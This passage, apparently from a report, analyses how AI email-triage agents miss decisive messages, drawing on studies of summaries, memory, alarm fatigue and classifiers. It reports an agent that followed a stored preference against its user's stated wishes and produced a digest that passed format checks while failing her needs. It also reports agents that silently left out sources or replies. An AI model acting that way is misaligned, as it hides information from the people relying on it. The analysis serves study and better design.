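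*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates such decisions to multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler learns the payoff of only the slot machine they play. In both cases, taking the action that looks best now may not reveal whether another is better. A designer can get that information by reserving a few places in each brief for unfamiliar items.

### Correcting for what the agent chose to show

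If an agent shows some items more readily than others, statisticians can correct for this with inverse propensity weighting. Each shown item counts as 1/e items, where e is the probability that the agent would show it:

estimated decisive share = (1/n) · Σ 1/eᵢ, summed over the decisive items shown

Suppose 1,000 letters arrive from unfamiliar official senders, ten of them are decisive, and the agent has a 5% chance of showing each one. Each decisive letter it shows then counts as 20 in the estimate of how many are decisive. The agent shows half a decisive letter on average, so the estimate is correct on average, at ten. But any single estimate is unreliable, because there is a 60% chance that the agent shows none of the ten, which gives an estimate of zero, and if it shows exactly one, the estimate is 20.

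The method fails if e is zero, because items with no chance of being shown never enter the sum and no other items stand in for them, however much data the agent collects. An agent with a fixed threshold has this problem, since it shows everything above the threshold and nothing below it. This rule minimises the principal's losses when the estimates are right, but it leaves no way to detect errors in them.

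Giving each letter a tiny chance of being shown satisfies the formula but helps little in practice. If that chance were 0.1%, the agent would have a 99% chance of showing none of the ten decisive letters and estimating zero. If it showed one, that letter would count as 1,000, and the agent would conclude that every letter was decisive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) raises the same concern about estimating how many posts on a platform break its rules, because highly variable weights can reduce precision.

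De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail here even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with judgements on which experts consistently agree. A lawyer's settled view of which letters need an answer could be used this way, but a principal's consistent habit of ignoring such letters would reinforce the mistake.

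Outcomes from other decision-makers can fill some gaps too. One bank may approve an applicant whom another would reject, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to work out how far the observed outcomes can reveal a model's errors. Triaging agents with different thresholds could provide similar evidence if their principals agreed to share it. Adding more copies of the same agent would not help if they all withheld letters from the same foreign tax office.

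## What is lost in retrieval, summaries and memory

An agent can score only the text that reaches it, and its principal can act only on the text that is delivered. Suppose an item must get through collection, scoring, summary and delivery, and each step keeps 95% of the decisive items that enter it. Then only 0.95⁴, or 81%, get through, and missing the other 19% loses the principal an average of 93 minutes a week. Even with perfect scoring, only 86% would get through, because the other three steps would still lose items.

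Losing information before scoring also makes the scores less accurate. With a separation of 2, the cost-based threshold lets through 74% of decisive messages and 9% of ordinary ones. A decisive message that arrives without its decisive sentence looks like an ordinary one, so its chance of reaching the principal drops to about 9%. If this happens to one decisive message in ten, overall recall falls to 68%. The developers may then look for a fault in the model, even though the sentence was lost before the message reached it.

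### Partial threads and silent sources

Livain (2026), in *Claude Cowork said nobody replied. The reply was message 28*, describes a daily check in which an AI agent compares open tasks with email. One morning the agent reported that Livain was still waiting for an answer in one thread. The answer had arrived days earlier, as the last of 28 messages, but the search tool had given the agent only a preview containing the oldest few.

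Livain fixed this with a rule instead of a better model. The agent must now open the whole thread and read the latest message before it decides whether anyone has replied. Livain also widened the search to the past seven days so that the agent would not miss a reply because of a weekend. The rule suits this task, but if the other side agreed to a price in message 27 and wrote "thanks" in message 28, an agent that looked only at the end would still miss the agreement.

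Length limits can cut off text in the same way. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues tested a hospital tool that could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined (*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 2026). Physicians complained about such limits 27 times, and one physician got a summary of just two notes. The tool ran on GPT-4 from March 2023. Newer models accept far more text (400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1), but that doesn't help an agent that reads only previews to save computation.

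Sometimes the agent itself decides not to open a message. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, gave an agent a fictional user, Morgan, who wanted a short brief based on recent emails. The agent listed the inbox, which held three relevant messages, and opened two of them. According to the third, trained interns could prepare a revision the next day, as long as the work fitted around Morgan's teaching. The agent's brief correctly covered a privacy risk and an unreliable file export but left the revision unassigned.

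A whole source can also drop out. *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest* (Cross, 2026) reports on a bot that Geoff Cox built and described in a HackerNoon post. It reads school messages and writes one digest each afternoon, plus a longer weekly one on Saturdays. Some messages arrive only in TalkingPoints, a school messaging app, and never by email. Cox counted roughly 13 announcements there in a sample week, as well as exchanges with three teachers or groups of teachers. On 10 October the weekly digest left out TalkingPoints entirely, with no indication that it was missing.

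A reader could have checked every item in that digest and found nothing wrong. The bot also sends nothing when no new messages arrive, so silence could mean a quiet day or a broken connection. Geoff Cox now requires the bot to check the app on every run and to put a warning at the top of the digest if it can't. Five days after skipping the source, the bot made the opposite mistake and wrongly reported that TalkingPoints had signed it out. It now confirms a sign-out by trying to open a page that only a signed-in user can reach.

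### What summaries leave out

The best evidence on summaries comes from medicine, where researchers often count omissions separately from hallucinations (statements that the source does not support). In August and September 2024, ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries of patient records for a study by Kahl and colleagues. They reported missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information five times. One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarised notes mentioned it. The count of omissions is probably too low, because a physician has to know the record to notice that something is missing.

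An older test found a smaller difference. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found omissions in 47% of 100 summaries by GPT-4 and hallucinations in 42%.

More recent models still omit many facts. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 included 78% of the facts in the reference answers on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73% and GPT 5.4 72%. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite included 43%. Omission was the main failure, ahead of hallucination. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers about cancer research, but both left information out. The smaller models in that test omitted less than the larger ones.

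A recall of 78% is less reassuring when a decision depends on several facts. If the principal needs to know what someone wants, by when and on what condition, and each fact has an independent 78% chance of being kept in the summary, all three will be kept 47% of the time. A good summariser should do better because it can prioritise important facts, but that doesn't protect a fact that seems minor on its own.

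In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for important omissions in summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 25 hospital stays. A detection program picked out ten sentences from each patient's notes that seemed important but were missing from the summary, and two clinicians reviewed each sentence separately. In 24 of the 25 stays, both agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission. Of the 250 sentences, at least one clinician confirmed 141 and both confirmed 71.

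These figures are somewhat uncertain. The researchers did not mix in sentences that were unimportant or already covered, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have confirmed those too. Each sentence also came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have influenced the clinicians. Of the sentences that at least one clinician confirmed, both confirmed only half, so they evidently disagreed a lot about what a summary needs.

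Commercial products have similar problems. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes on 142 consultations, written by three AI scribes, which are programs that draft a clinician's notes from a recorded conversation. About 31% of the notes contained at least one verified failure, and the largest group of failures involved missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

Long documents add to the difficulty. In *Gavel* (2026), a test of legal summaries, 10 of 12 models had a precision at least 10 points higher than their recall, so their summaries were more accurate than complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.6 for precision and 55.3 for recall. The overall scores of three models that accept very long inputs fell by 4 to 11 points as the case files grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. On the longest cases, most proprietary models wrote 500 to 800 words, while human summaries averaged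 about 1,200. Some of the omissions therefore result from brevity, and asking for a longer summary might recover them.

People leave things out too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, most commonly a missing fact. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above the human one in 25 of 70 cases, and in those cases the AI tended to be better at keeping important information. However, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) finds that human summaries are still more informative and faithful across several subjects. These studies did not test a quick skim, which is often a busy principal's realistic alternative to an AI summary.

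### Exceptions, caveats and negations

Suppose an insurer writes, "Your cover renews on 1 December unless you object by 15 November", and an agent's brief shortens this to "Insurance renews on 1 December." The brief is accurate and keeps the main point. But if the principal would have let the policy renew anyway, the main point changes no action, and all of the message's value was in the exception that the brief omitted.

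There is good evidence that summaries drop qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, but all the models tested are well over a year older than today's.

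Summaries can also reverse a finding. The errors that Williams and colleagues list include a negative examination that GPT-4 reported as positive and an abnormal scan that it reported as normal. The list contains only three errors of these two kinds, far fewer than the hallucinations, but a reader cannot detect one without opening the original.

The evidence on expressions of doubt is mixed. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos removed conversational hedges, the equivalents of "I guess", but made formal expressions of uncertainty relatively more prominent. By contrast, Fox and colleagues found that in notes by human clinicians, a doctor's "I think" sometimes became a definite diagnosis. These studies show that caveats disappear often enough to matter, and a caveat is frequently the part that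 would change a decision. However, the studies count different things, so they don't establish that exceptions and caveats disappear more often than main points.

### Memory that changes the priorities

An agent that works for someone over months also keeps notes on that person's preferences, relationships and routines, and uses them to judge new mail. Qin and colleagues tested such notes with 20 fictional users, who each worked with an agent over 25 sessions.

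One user asked an agent for a digest of four emails: an urgent note from her roommate Dani about their shared studio, a message about a same-day call for an illustration job, an invitation to a loud networking event, and a licensing newsletter. She had already told the agent that Dani was a long-trusted friend, that loud networking events made her uncomfortable, and that she wanted uninterrupted time to draw.

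The memory system, MemOS, retrieved 20 records. The first three repeated the user's current request, and none identified Dani as a close friend. The agent followed the sixth, which recorded a preference for "automatic reassignment without reviewing relationship or workload context", even though this conflicted with what she had said. The digest recommended reassigning both Dani's note and the client call, and it presented the networking event as a yes-or-no choice. It passed every automatic format check because it had the right file name, headings and priority column, but it scored zero on all three personal requirements.

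Qin and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, but memory failures were common in their tests. The agent succeeded in 14% of sessions with MemOS, 21% with the memory built into Claude Code and 41% with the researchers' own system. When they gave it exactly the memories it needed, it succeeded in 86%. So the agent could usually do the tasks, and it failed mainly because it did not get the right memories in a usable form.

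These rates are weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant missorts mail, because the researchers designed most of the tasks to depend on memory and the results depend heavily on the main model. On a subset of the tests, replacing Qwen3.7-Plus with DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised success with one built-in memory from 10% to 31%. A more general finding is that the causes of failure shift over time. In three systems that the researchers examined closely, missing records accounted for 40% of memory failures in early sessions and 27% in late ones. The rest came from failing to connect related records or choosing the wrong one, which more storage would not solve.

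A wrong stored preference can affect every later item it applies to, whereas a bad summary spoils only one. Suppose a mistaken note leads an agent to hide all mail from one sender, who accounts for a twentieth of the principal's decisive items. Over a year, the principal would miss 2.6 decisive items on average and lose 1,300 minutes. The agent would get no feedback on the hidden mail, as with the letters from the foreign tax office, so it would have no reason to doubt the note.

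### Senders who write for the summary

Companies that want attention are adapting to AI filters. Salesforce's *How to Win the Battle for Attention in the Agentic Email Inbox*, a guide for marketers whose readers may now see only a summary of their emails, recommends putting the strongest selling point in the first 100 characters and listing key facts under clear labels. It advises writing "Pay your $50 utility bill by Friday" instead of "Your bill is ready", because Gmail's AI is more likely to pick out an explicit task with a deadline. It also suggests ending emails with a real question, since a reply strongly signals that the sender belongs in the main inbox.

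Salesforce sells marketing software and gives no measurements, so its guide is evidence of what senders are being told, not of what works. Much of the advice also helps readers, because a real bill with a plain deadline is easier for both a person and an agent to handle. It becomes a problem when an advertisement takes the same form, such as "Claim your 20% discount by Friday".

Imitation of this kind makes decisive and ordinary messages harder to tell apart. If senders used urgent wording in a fifth of ordinary messages, raising those messages' scores by one standard deviation, while decisive messages stayed the same, then with a starting separation of 2 and an unchanged criterion, the agent would show 144 messages a week instead of 90. If the principal will still read only 90, the agent has to raise its criterion, and recall falls from 74% to 63%. The agent then shows messages from companies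 that have studied the filter in place of those from a lawyer or tax office that still writes in calm official prose.

Senders can also make their own important emails easier to miss. Salesforce warns that if customers keep ignoring a company's promotions, its transactional emails may eventually be demoted too. A bank that sends too many loan offers could cause its own fraud alert to be demoted. Salesforce also notes that an AI may fail to recognise the content of an email made mostly of images and so omit it from a summary. A scanned letter from a court could be omitted for the same reason.

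### Reporting what the agent did not read

Better scoring will not recover text that the agent never had, but a good brief can at least reveal the gap. The simplest tool is a coverage report, a short list of what the agent read and what it didn't. For one day's mail at the café business, it might look like this:

| Source | New items | Read in full | Read in part | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
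| Email | 98 | 90 | 8 | Attachments too long |
| Team chat | 45 | 45 | 0 | None |
| Accounting | Unknown | 0 | 0 | Sign-in expired on Tuesday |

Below it, the agent could add that it had shown five of the 143 known items and withheld 138. The owner would see that the brief could not rule out a missing invoice.

A count also helps spot failures over time. If TalkingPoints normally carries 13 announcements a week and they arrive independently, a week with none should happen about twice in a million weeks. Outside school holidays, a zero therefore almost certainly means a broken connection. Ordinary software can do this counting, which is safer than asking a language model to describe its own coverage. Geoff Cox's published template for such bots divides the work in a similar way: the AI finds and judges items, and ordinary code writes the output. The template also requires even a failed run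 to produce a report with a section on what went wrong.

The principal needs a quick way to reach the source of each item that does appear. Kagi, a search company that now offers email, links each of its highlights to the original message. Links are easy to add and worth having, but they help only a reader who already suspects that something is missing. Quoting the sentence that contains a deadline, an amount or an exception is more reliable, because the insurer's "unless you object" then appears in the brief itself. Five quotations of 20 words each would add about half a minute of reading.

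The same approach can expose memory errors. The digest about Dani mentioned the preference it relied on, so its reader had a chance to object. An agent could routinely name any stored preference that lowered an item's rank and offer to delete it. If a preference removed items altogether, the agent would have to list that preference separately, with the number of messages it hid.

Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI evaluation, found that asking a second model whether a summary left anything out works badly. They made 500 pairs of medical notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error, and had a GPT-family model score them under eight sets of instructions. The model told the flawed note from the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.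 Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the model to point at.

Changing the task helped more than changing the wording of the question. Fox and colleagues had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. The more sensitive of two versions flagged only 37% of notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6% of correct ones. Physicians in an earlier study, on a different task, caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions. An agent that summarizes an inbox could similarly list every request, deadline and condition in the original messages and check each against the brief.

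The detector that Lin and colleagues built works similarly, but first ranks the source sentences by importance and checks only the top 100. It takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary, or at most about $47 a year for a daily brief. However, it learned to rank importance from the sentences that clinicians had included in 5,000 past summaries. A version trained on a principal's past briefs would be good at detecting when the usual items were missing, but much worse at detecting the omission of something no earlier brief had contained.

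## How readers respond to alerts and to silence

Recall counts the decisive items that an agent shows, but showing an item achieves nothing until the principal reads it and acts on it. Effective recall includes both steps:

effective recall = P(the agent shows the item) × P(the principal reads it and acts on it, once shown)

Showing more messages raises the first probability and may lower the second. In the earlier threshold calculations, an agent with a separation of 2 caught 64% of decisive messages by showing 50 messages a week, and 96% by showing about 420. The reading rates below are invented and assumed to fall in a straight line from the first row to the last.

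| Messages shown per week | Agent's recall | Share the principal reads (invented) | Effective recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 95% | 61% |
| 90 | 74% | 90% | 67% |
| 135 | 81% | 85% | 69% |
| 420 | 96% | 50% | 48% |

The agent in the last row catches far more than the one in the first, but its principal misses more decisive items and loses 260 minutes a week to those misses instead of 196. On these figures, effective recall peaks at around 135 messages, not at the shortest brief.

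Fatigue also raises the threshold for showing a message from 0.2% to nearly 0.3%, because adding a message to the 90-message brief makes the principal slightly less likely to read the others. This loses about 20 seconds on average.

The last row assumes that the principal skips messages at random. If the agent sorted the 420 messages by score and the principal read the top half, the principal would see the decisive one 88% of the time. Sorting is therefore an easy way to make up for skipped messages in a long brief, but it doesn't help with alerts that arrive one at a time.

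### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a weakening of people's response to alarms after they have heard many, most of them false or unimportant. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that researchers have not agreed on a definition, so results from different studies are hard to compare. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are then false, and people may respond more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

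Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Of these studies, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In a study cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. But such reports don't measure how many real emergencies went unanswered.

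Extra alarms can delay responses to severe ones only slightly. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical, caused by problems such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132. The median for severe alarms rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and the median for less severe ones rose by one second for every 4.8. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false or whether any delay harmed a patient.

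The monitors made a different sound for each level of severity, which may have helped staff keep responding quickly to the worst alarms. A triaging agent could also label its alerts by severity, but only using its own estimates, so it would probably give a low-severity label to an unfamiliar letter with a 2% chance of being a legal claim.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found a larger effect among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. On that estimate, a clinician who gets four reminders a visit instead of three accepts about 7% fewer in total, since 4 × 0.7 is 2.8. The table above shows the same pattern. However, the study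 compared clinicians with one another, and those with more reminders may have had less useful ones.

Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of total workload, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. In an earlier study they cite, however, the response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. An agent's designer might reasonably start by removing repeats, since this does not reduce recall if the principal read the item the first time.

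Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts in the research that Ancker and colleagues review. These rates are poor evidence of fatigue because an override may be a justified decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes. When decisive items are rare, most dismissals are justified.

To measure fatigue properly, researchers need to know which alerts deserved a response. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test where this was known. Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Every tester saw the command, but only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about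 5% after 50 or more requests. In terms of effective recall, the probability that the reader saw the item was 100%, and the probability that the reader responded correctly was 13.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They evidently still pay attention when a request is less routine and contains more to disagree with.

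Air traffic control is the best-known exception. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one or respond late. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. Evidence on drivers is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that false alarms made drivers less likely to heed warnings, but some earlier studies found similar responses at different false-alarm rates.

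The controllers could watch the aircraft themselves, and about half of their alerts were true. Someone who relies on a triaging agent with a 0.2% threshold has no such independent view, and more than 99% of the messages shown are false alarms. Computer security is a closer comparison. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. It also defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which analysts make no decision. If analysts skipped 30% of alerts at random, their effective recall could not exceed 70%, however good the detection software.

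### Why people stop checking

People also respond to an agent's silence. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a system sounds an alert, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. These adjustments would be useful if people saw both kinds of error, but a principal rarely sees the misses, so they may grow impatient with the alerts while still trusting the silence.

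Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little while attention is elsewhere. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention, which is also when they are most likely to want a triaging agent. *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code* notes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple warnings or practice do not eliminate it.

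In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes testing Muse, dots and Duet, each of which summarised the main items in his inbox every morning. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself. A few months later he was comfortable "giving up the controls", largely because he found them good at cutting through noise and identifying what mattered. He may be right about them, but one person's experience proves little either way.

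A few months without a noticed miss are weak evidence that an agent catches most decisive items. Suppose one such item arrives each week and the principal notices one in ten of the agent's misses. The chance of noticing no misses in 12 weeks is 54% if the agent's recall is 50%, and 89% if its recall is 90%. A principal who initially thought the two recall levels equally likely would be only 62% confident of having the better agent after 12 weeks without noticing a miss.

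People sometimes trust automation too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people depend more on diagnostic systems as the systems become more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. Distrust can also help. In one study, drivers who ignored an unreliable warning system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A principal can waste time checking a good triaging agent's work or lose decisive items by trusting a poor agent.

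### When good advice leads to worse decisions

Checking less can be rational. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a fully rational person who receives AI advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. They distinguish the quality of the final decision from the effort that went into it.

In their medical example, 60% of patients have a condition that makes treatment harmful (a payoff of −3), 30% have a mild illness that treatment helps (+1), and 10% have a severe one that it helps a lot (+3). Without AI, the doctor does some testing. With an AI that identifies the severe cases perfectly, the doctor treats those patients without testing. Only one in three of the remaining patients would benefit from treatment, and testing them is no longer worth the cost, so the doctor treats none of them.

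| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of testing | 0.244 | 0 |
| Quality minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The quality of the decisions falls by 17.6%, although the advice was never wrong and the doctor is better off overall. The loss falls on the patients with mild illness. Someone who reads their own mail both does the checking and suffers the losses from not checking, so skipping some checks may be worthwhile. It is more worrying when an employee saves the effort and a customer suffers from the missed message.

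Chen and colleagues prove that advice can lower decision quality in this way only when there are at least three possibilities, so it cannot happen when items are simply "decisive" or "ordinary". The AI in their example catches every case with the highest stakes, so the example does not show that advice makes people miss rare, serious items.

Their second example is closer to an inbox. A reviewer sorts cases into three serious categories, each worth 30 points if correctly identified, and a routine one worth 5. Without advice, the reviewer puts all their effort into distinguishing the serious categories. Four times in five, the AI's advice raises the probability that a case is routine from 62% to 70%. The reviewer then starts to consider the routine label and puts less effort into telling the serious categories apart. Decision quality falls by only 0.6%, while the effort of gathering information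 falls by almost half.

The model assumes that people know exactly how reliable the advice is. A principal who doesn't know an agent's recall could check much less or much more than they should according to the model. Chen and colleagues advise organisations that adopt AI to record follow-up checks as well as final decisions. With a triaging agent, that could mean recording how often people open the original messages or search the archive.

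### Limiting interruptions

A designer can also control how much of the principal's attention an agent uses. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested interruption budgets, which cap the number of optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Required exchanges, such as confirming a customer's identity, don't count. The researchers also charged each question a cost in attention:

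attention cost = sum over questions of [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Here r is a score out of 20 for how easy the question is to read, and v is a score out of 10 for how valuable its answer seems when the agent asks. A separate language model assigns both scores. A clear and necessary question with r = 18 and v = 9 has a cost of 1.2 units. A confusing question that the agent could have answered itself, with r = 10 and v = 2, has a cost of 2.3. Two human annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time.

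Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer service and shopping tasks, with another model playing a user who revealed preferences only when asked.

| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Task reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because agents that asked no questions still earned about 72% of the full reward. A limit of one question therefore seems to lose little total reward, but it gives up half of the gain that asking could achieve. Having the agent check each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%, with little loss of reward.

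The value scores cover only the questions an agent asked. In the shopping tasks, the user held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and even agents with no limit obtained only 31% of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missed requirements were the larger problem there and recommend reporting recall alongside question value.

A hard cap can also block alerts about rare, costly items. Suppose an agent with three interruptions a day has used them to ask about dinner, and then the letter from the earlier example arrives. Telling the principal about it is worth $190, but the agent has no interruptions left. If the agent instead paid a few dollars for each interruption, it would send the alert. However, a cap does reduce attention cost, whereas telling the models to ask sparingly reduced it by only 16%, and a rule that compared each question's estimated value with a price did not reduce it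 at all. A designer could keep the cap and exempt high-stakes items, just as Zhang and colleagues exempted required exchanges. The tests don't show how well that would work, because they included no rare, very costly errors and the simulated users never grew tired.

### When several tasks need the same person

A question also delays the other questions waiting for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search for it, ask the person they all share, or continue with other work. The person is not always available and answers one question at a time. They penalize each search, interruption, answer and period of delay, and the penalty for delay is larger for some tasks than for others.

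No score calculated for each task separately can always put the questions in the best order. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can answer, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, because a successful search leaves the person free for the third task.

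Wang and colleagues put a price on this kind of congestion:

price of sharing = cost of two tasks that share one person − cost if each had its own

When neither agent can find the answer itself and no other work remains, the price is the lower hourly delay cost times the average wait for the person. If delays cost $4 an hour for one task and $1 for the other, and the person becomes available every two hours on average, the price is $2, because the task with the lower delay cost waits two hours longer.

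The policy adds these congestion penalties for every pair of tasks and chooses the plan with the lowest total loss. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average loss was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Most of this reduction came from sensible choices within each task, since a policy that made those choices but ignored congestion had only about 1% more loss. The advantage of accounting for congestion grew to 12% with 48 tasks. In a small test with language models handling purchases, that advantage averaged 11% when the person was rarely available and searching carried a high penalty, though results varied greatly between the ten sets of tasks.

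An agent with other work to do can be better off asking before it gets stuck, because the person may answer while it works. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask.

In this model, however, a neglected question only causes delay. Every answer is correct, the person never tires, and every task eventually gets finished. The set of tasks is also fixed, whereas new messages keep arriving in an inbox, so a question whose delay does little harm could wait indefinitely behind more pressing ones. The harm from delay also grows at a constant rate in the model, which fits deadlines badly, including the one for answering the legal letter.

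## How often present systems miss

No large study appears to have measured how often a personal assistant misses important mail. The closest evidence comes from one researcher's inbox and from medical triage, where researchers count under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs.

### One inbox, eleven systems

Lucca runs an agent called Foyer that sorts a personal inbox, drafts replies and creates tasks. It had labelled every email by type, such as request or newsletter, but nobody had checked the labels. On 231 emails in Italian and English, Foyer's labels matched a human reviewer's 28% of the time. Labelling every email an update, the most common type, would have matched 57% of the time.

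Lucca then compared eleven systems on the same emails. They included Foyer's stored labels, the simple trained classifier described earlier, general language models such as Gemma 4, and decision models, which give a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. The reviewer had also marked whether each email needed a reply, needed action within 48 hours, or was noise the agent should ignore. The reviewer marked 68 emails as needing a reply or action. In this study, a miss is one of those 68 emails that a system ignored as noise.

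| System | Correct message type | Correct on noise | Misses, of 68 | Noise left in inbox, of 119 | Useless tasks created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 79% | 90% | 12 (18%) | 4 | 2 |
| Nimble v4-max (decision model) | 70% | 86% | 8 (12%) | 19 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73% | 77% | 5 (7%) | 46 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 74% | 81% | 3 (4%) | 40 | 19 |
| Jev (decision model) | 73% | 78% | 3 (4%) | 43 | 17 |
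| Tev1 0.8B (small decision model) | 62% | 63% | 25 (37%) | 40 | 11 |

The classifier had the highest accuracy on every question, including whether an email was noise, though its lead over the best hosted model was never statistically significant. Yet it ignored four times as many wanted emails as Gemma 4 26B. The classifier's failure to recognise the two rarest types barely affected its accuracy because they made up only eight of the 231 emails.

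Signal detection theory helps explain the difference. The classifier kept 82% of wanted emails (hits) and 3% of noise emails (false alarms), which corresponds to a separation of about 2.8 between the two kinds. Gemma 4 26B kept 96% and 34%, a separation of about 2.1. On these figures, the classifier distinguished wanted emails from noise at least as well as Gemma did, but its threshold for keeping an email was much stricter.

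An agent can also keep an email but fail to act on it. The classifier, Nimble and both Gemma models each created a task for only a quarter of the emails that needed one. The others could stay in the inbox, where the owner might still find them, but an owner who reads only what the agent raises would miss those too.

### Putting a price on a missed email

To choose between a system that misses more and one that makes more work, Lucca wrote the total cost as

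L(c) = c·m + t + 0.5·d + n

Here m is the number of misses, t the number of useless tasks, d the number of unneeded draft replies and n the number of noise emails left in the inbox. The unit is one useless task, so c is the number of useless tasks that are as bad as one missed email.

The classifier's cost is 12c + 9.5, and Gemma 4 26B's is 3c + 69.5. The classifier has the lower cost when c is below about 6.7, and Gemma does when c is above that.

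Lucca also gave the classifier a new threshold for noise, chosen on training emails to minimise the cost at c = 10. On emails outside the training set, its misses fell from 12 to 7, but the number of noise emails it left in the inbox rose from 4 to 33. Its cost became 7c + 39.5, the lowest of the three when c is between 6 and 7.5. The new rates correspond to a separation of only 1.9, so the classifier may not distinguish wanted mail from noise any better than Gemma does.

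| | Cost | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
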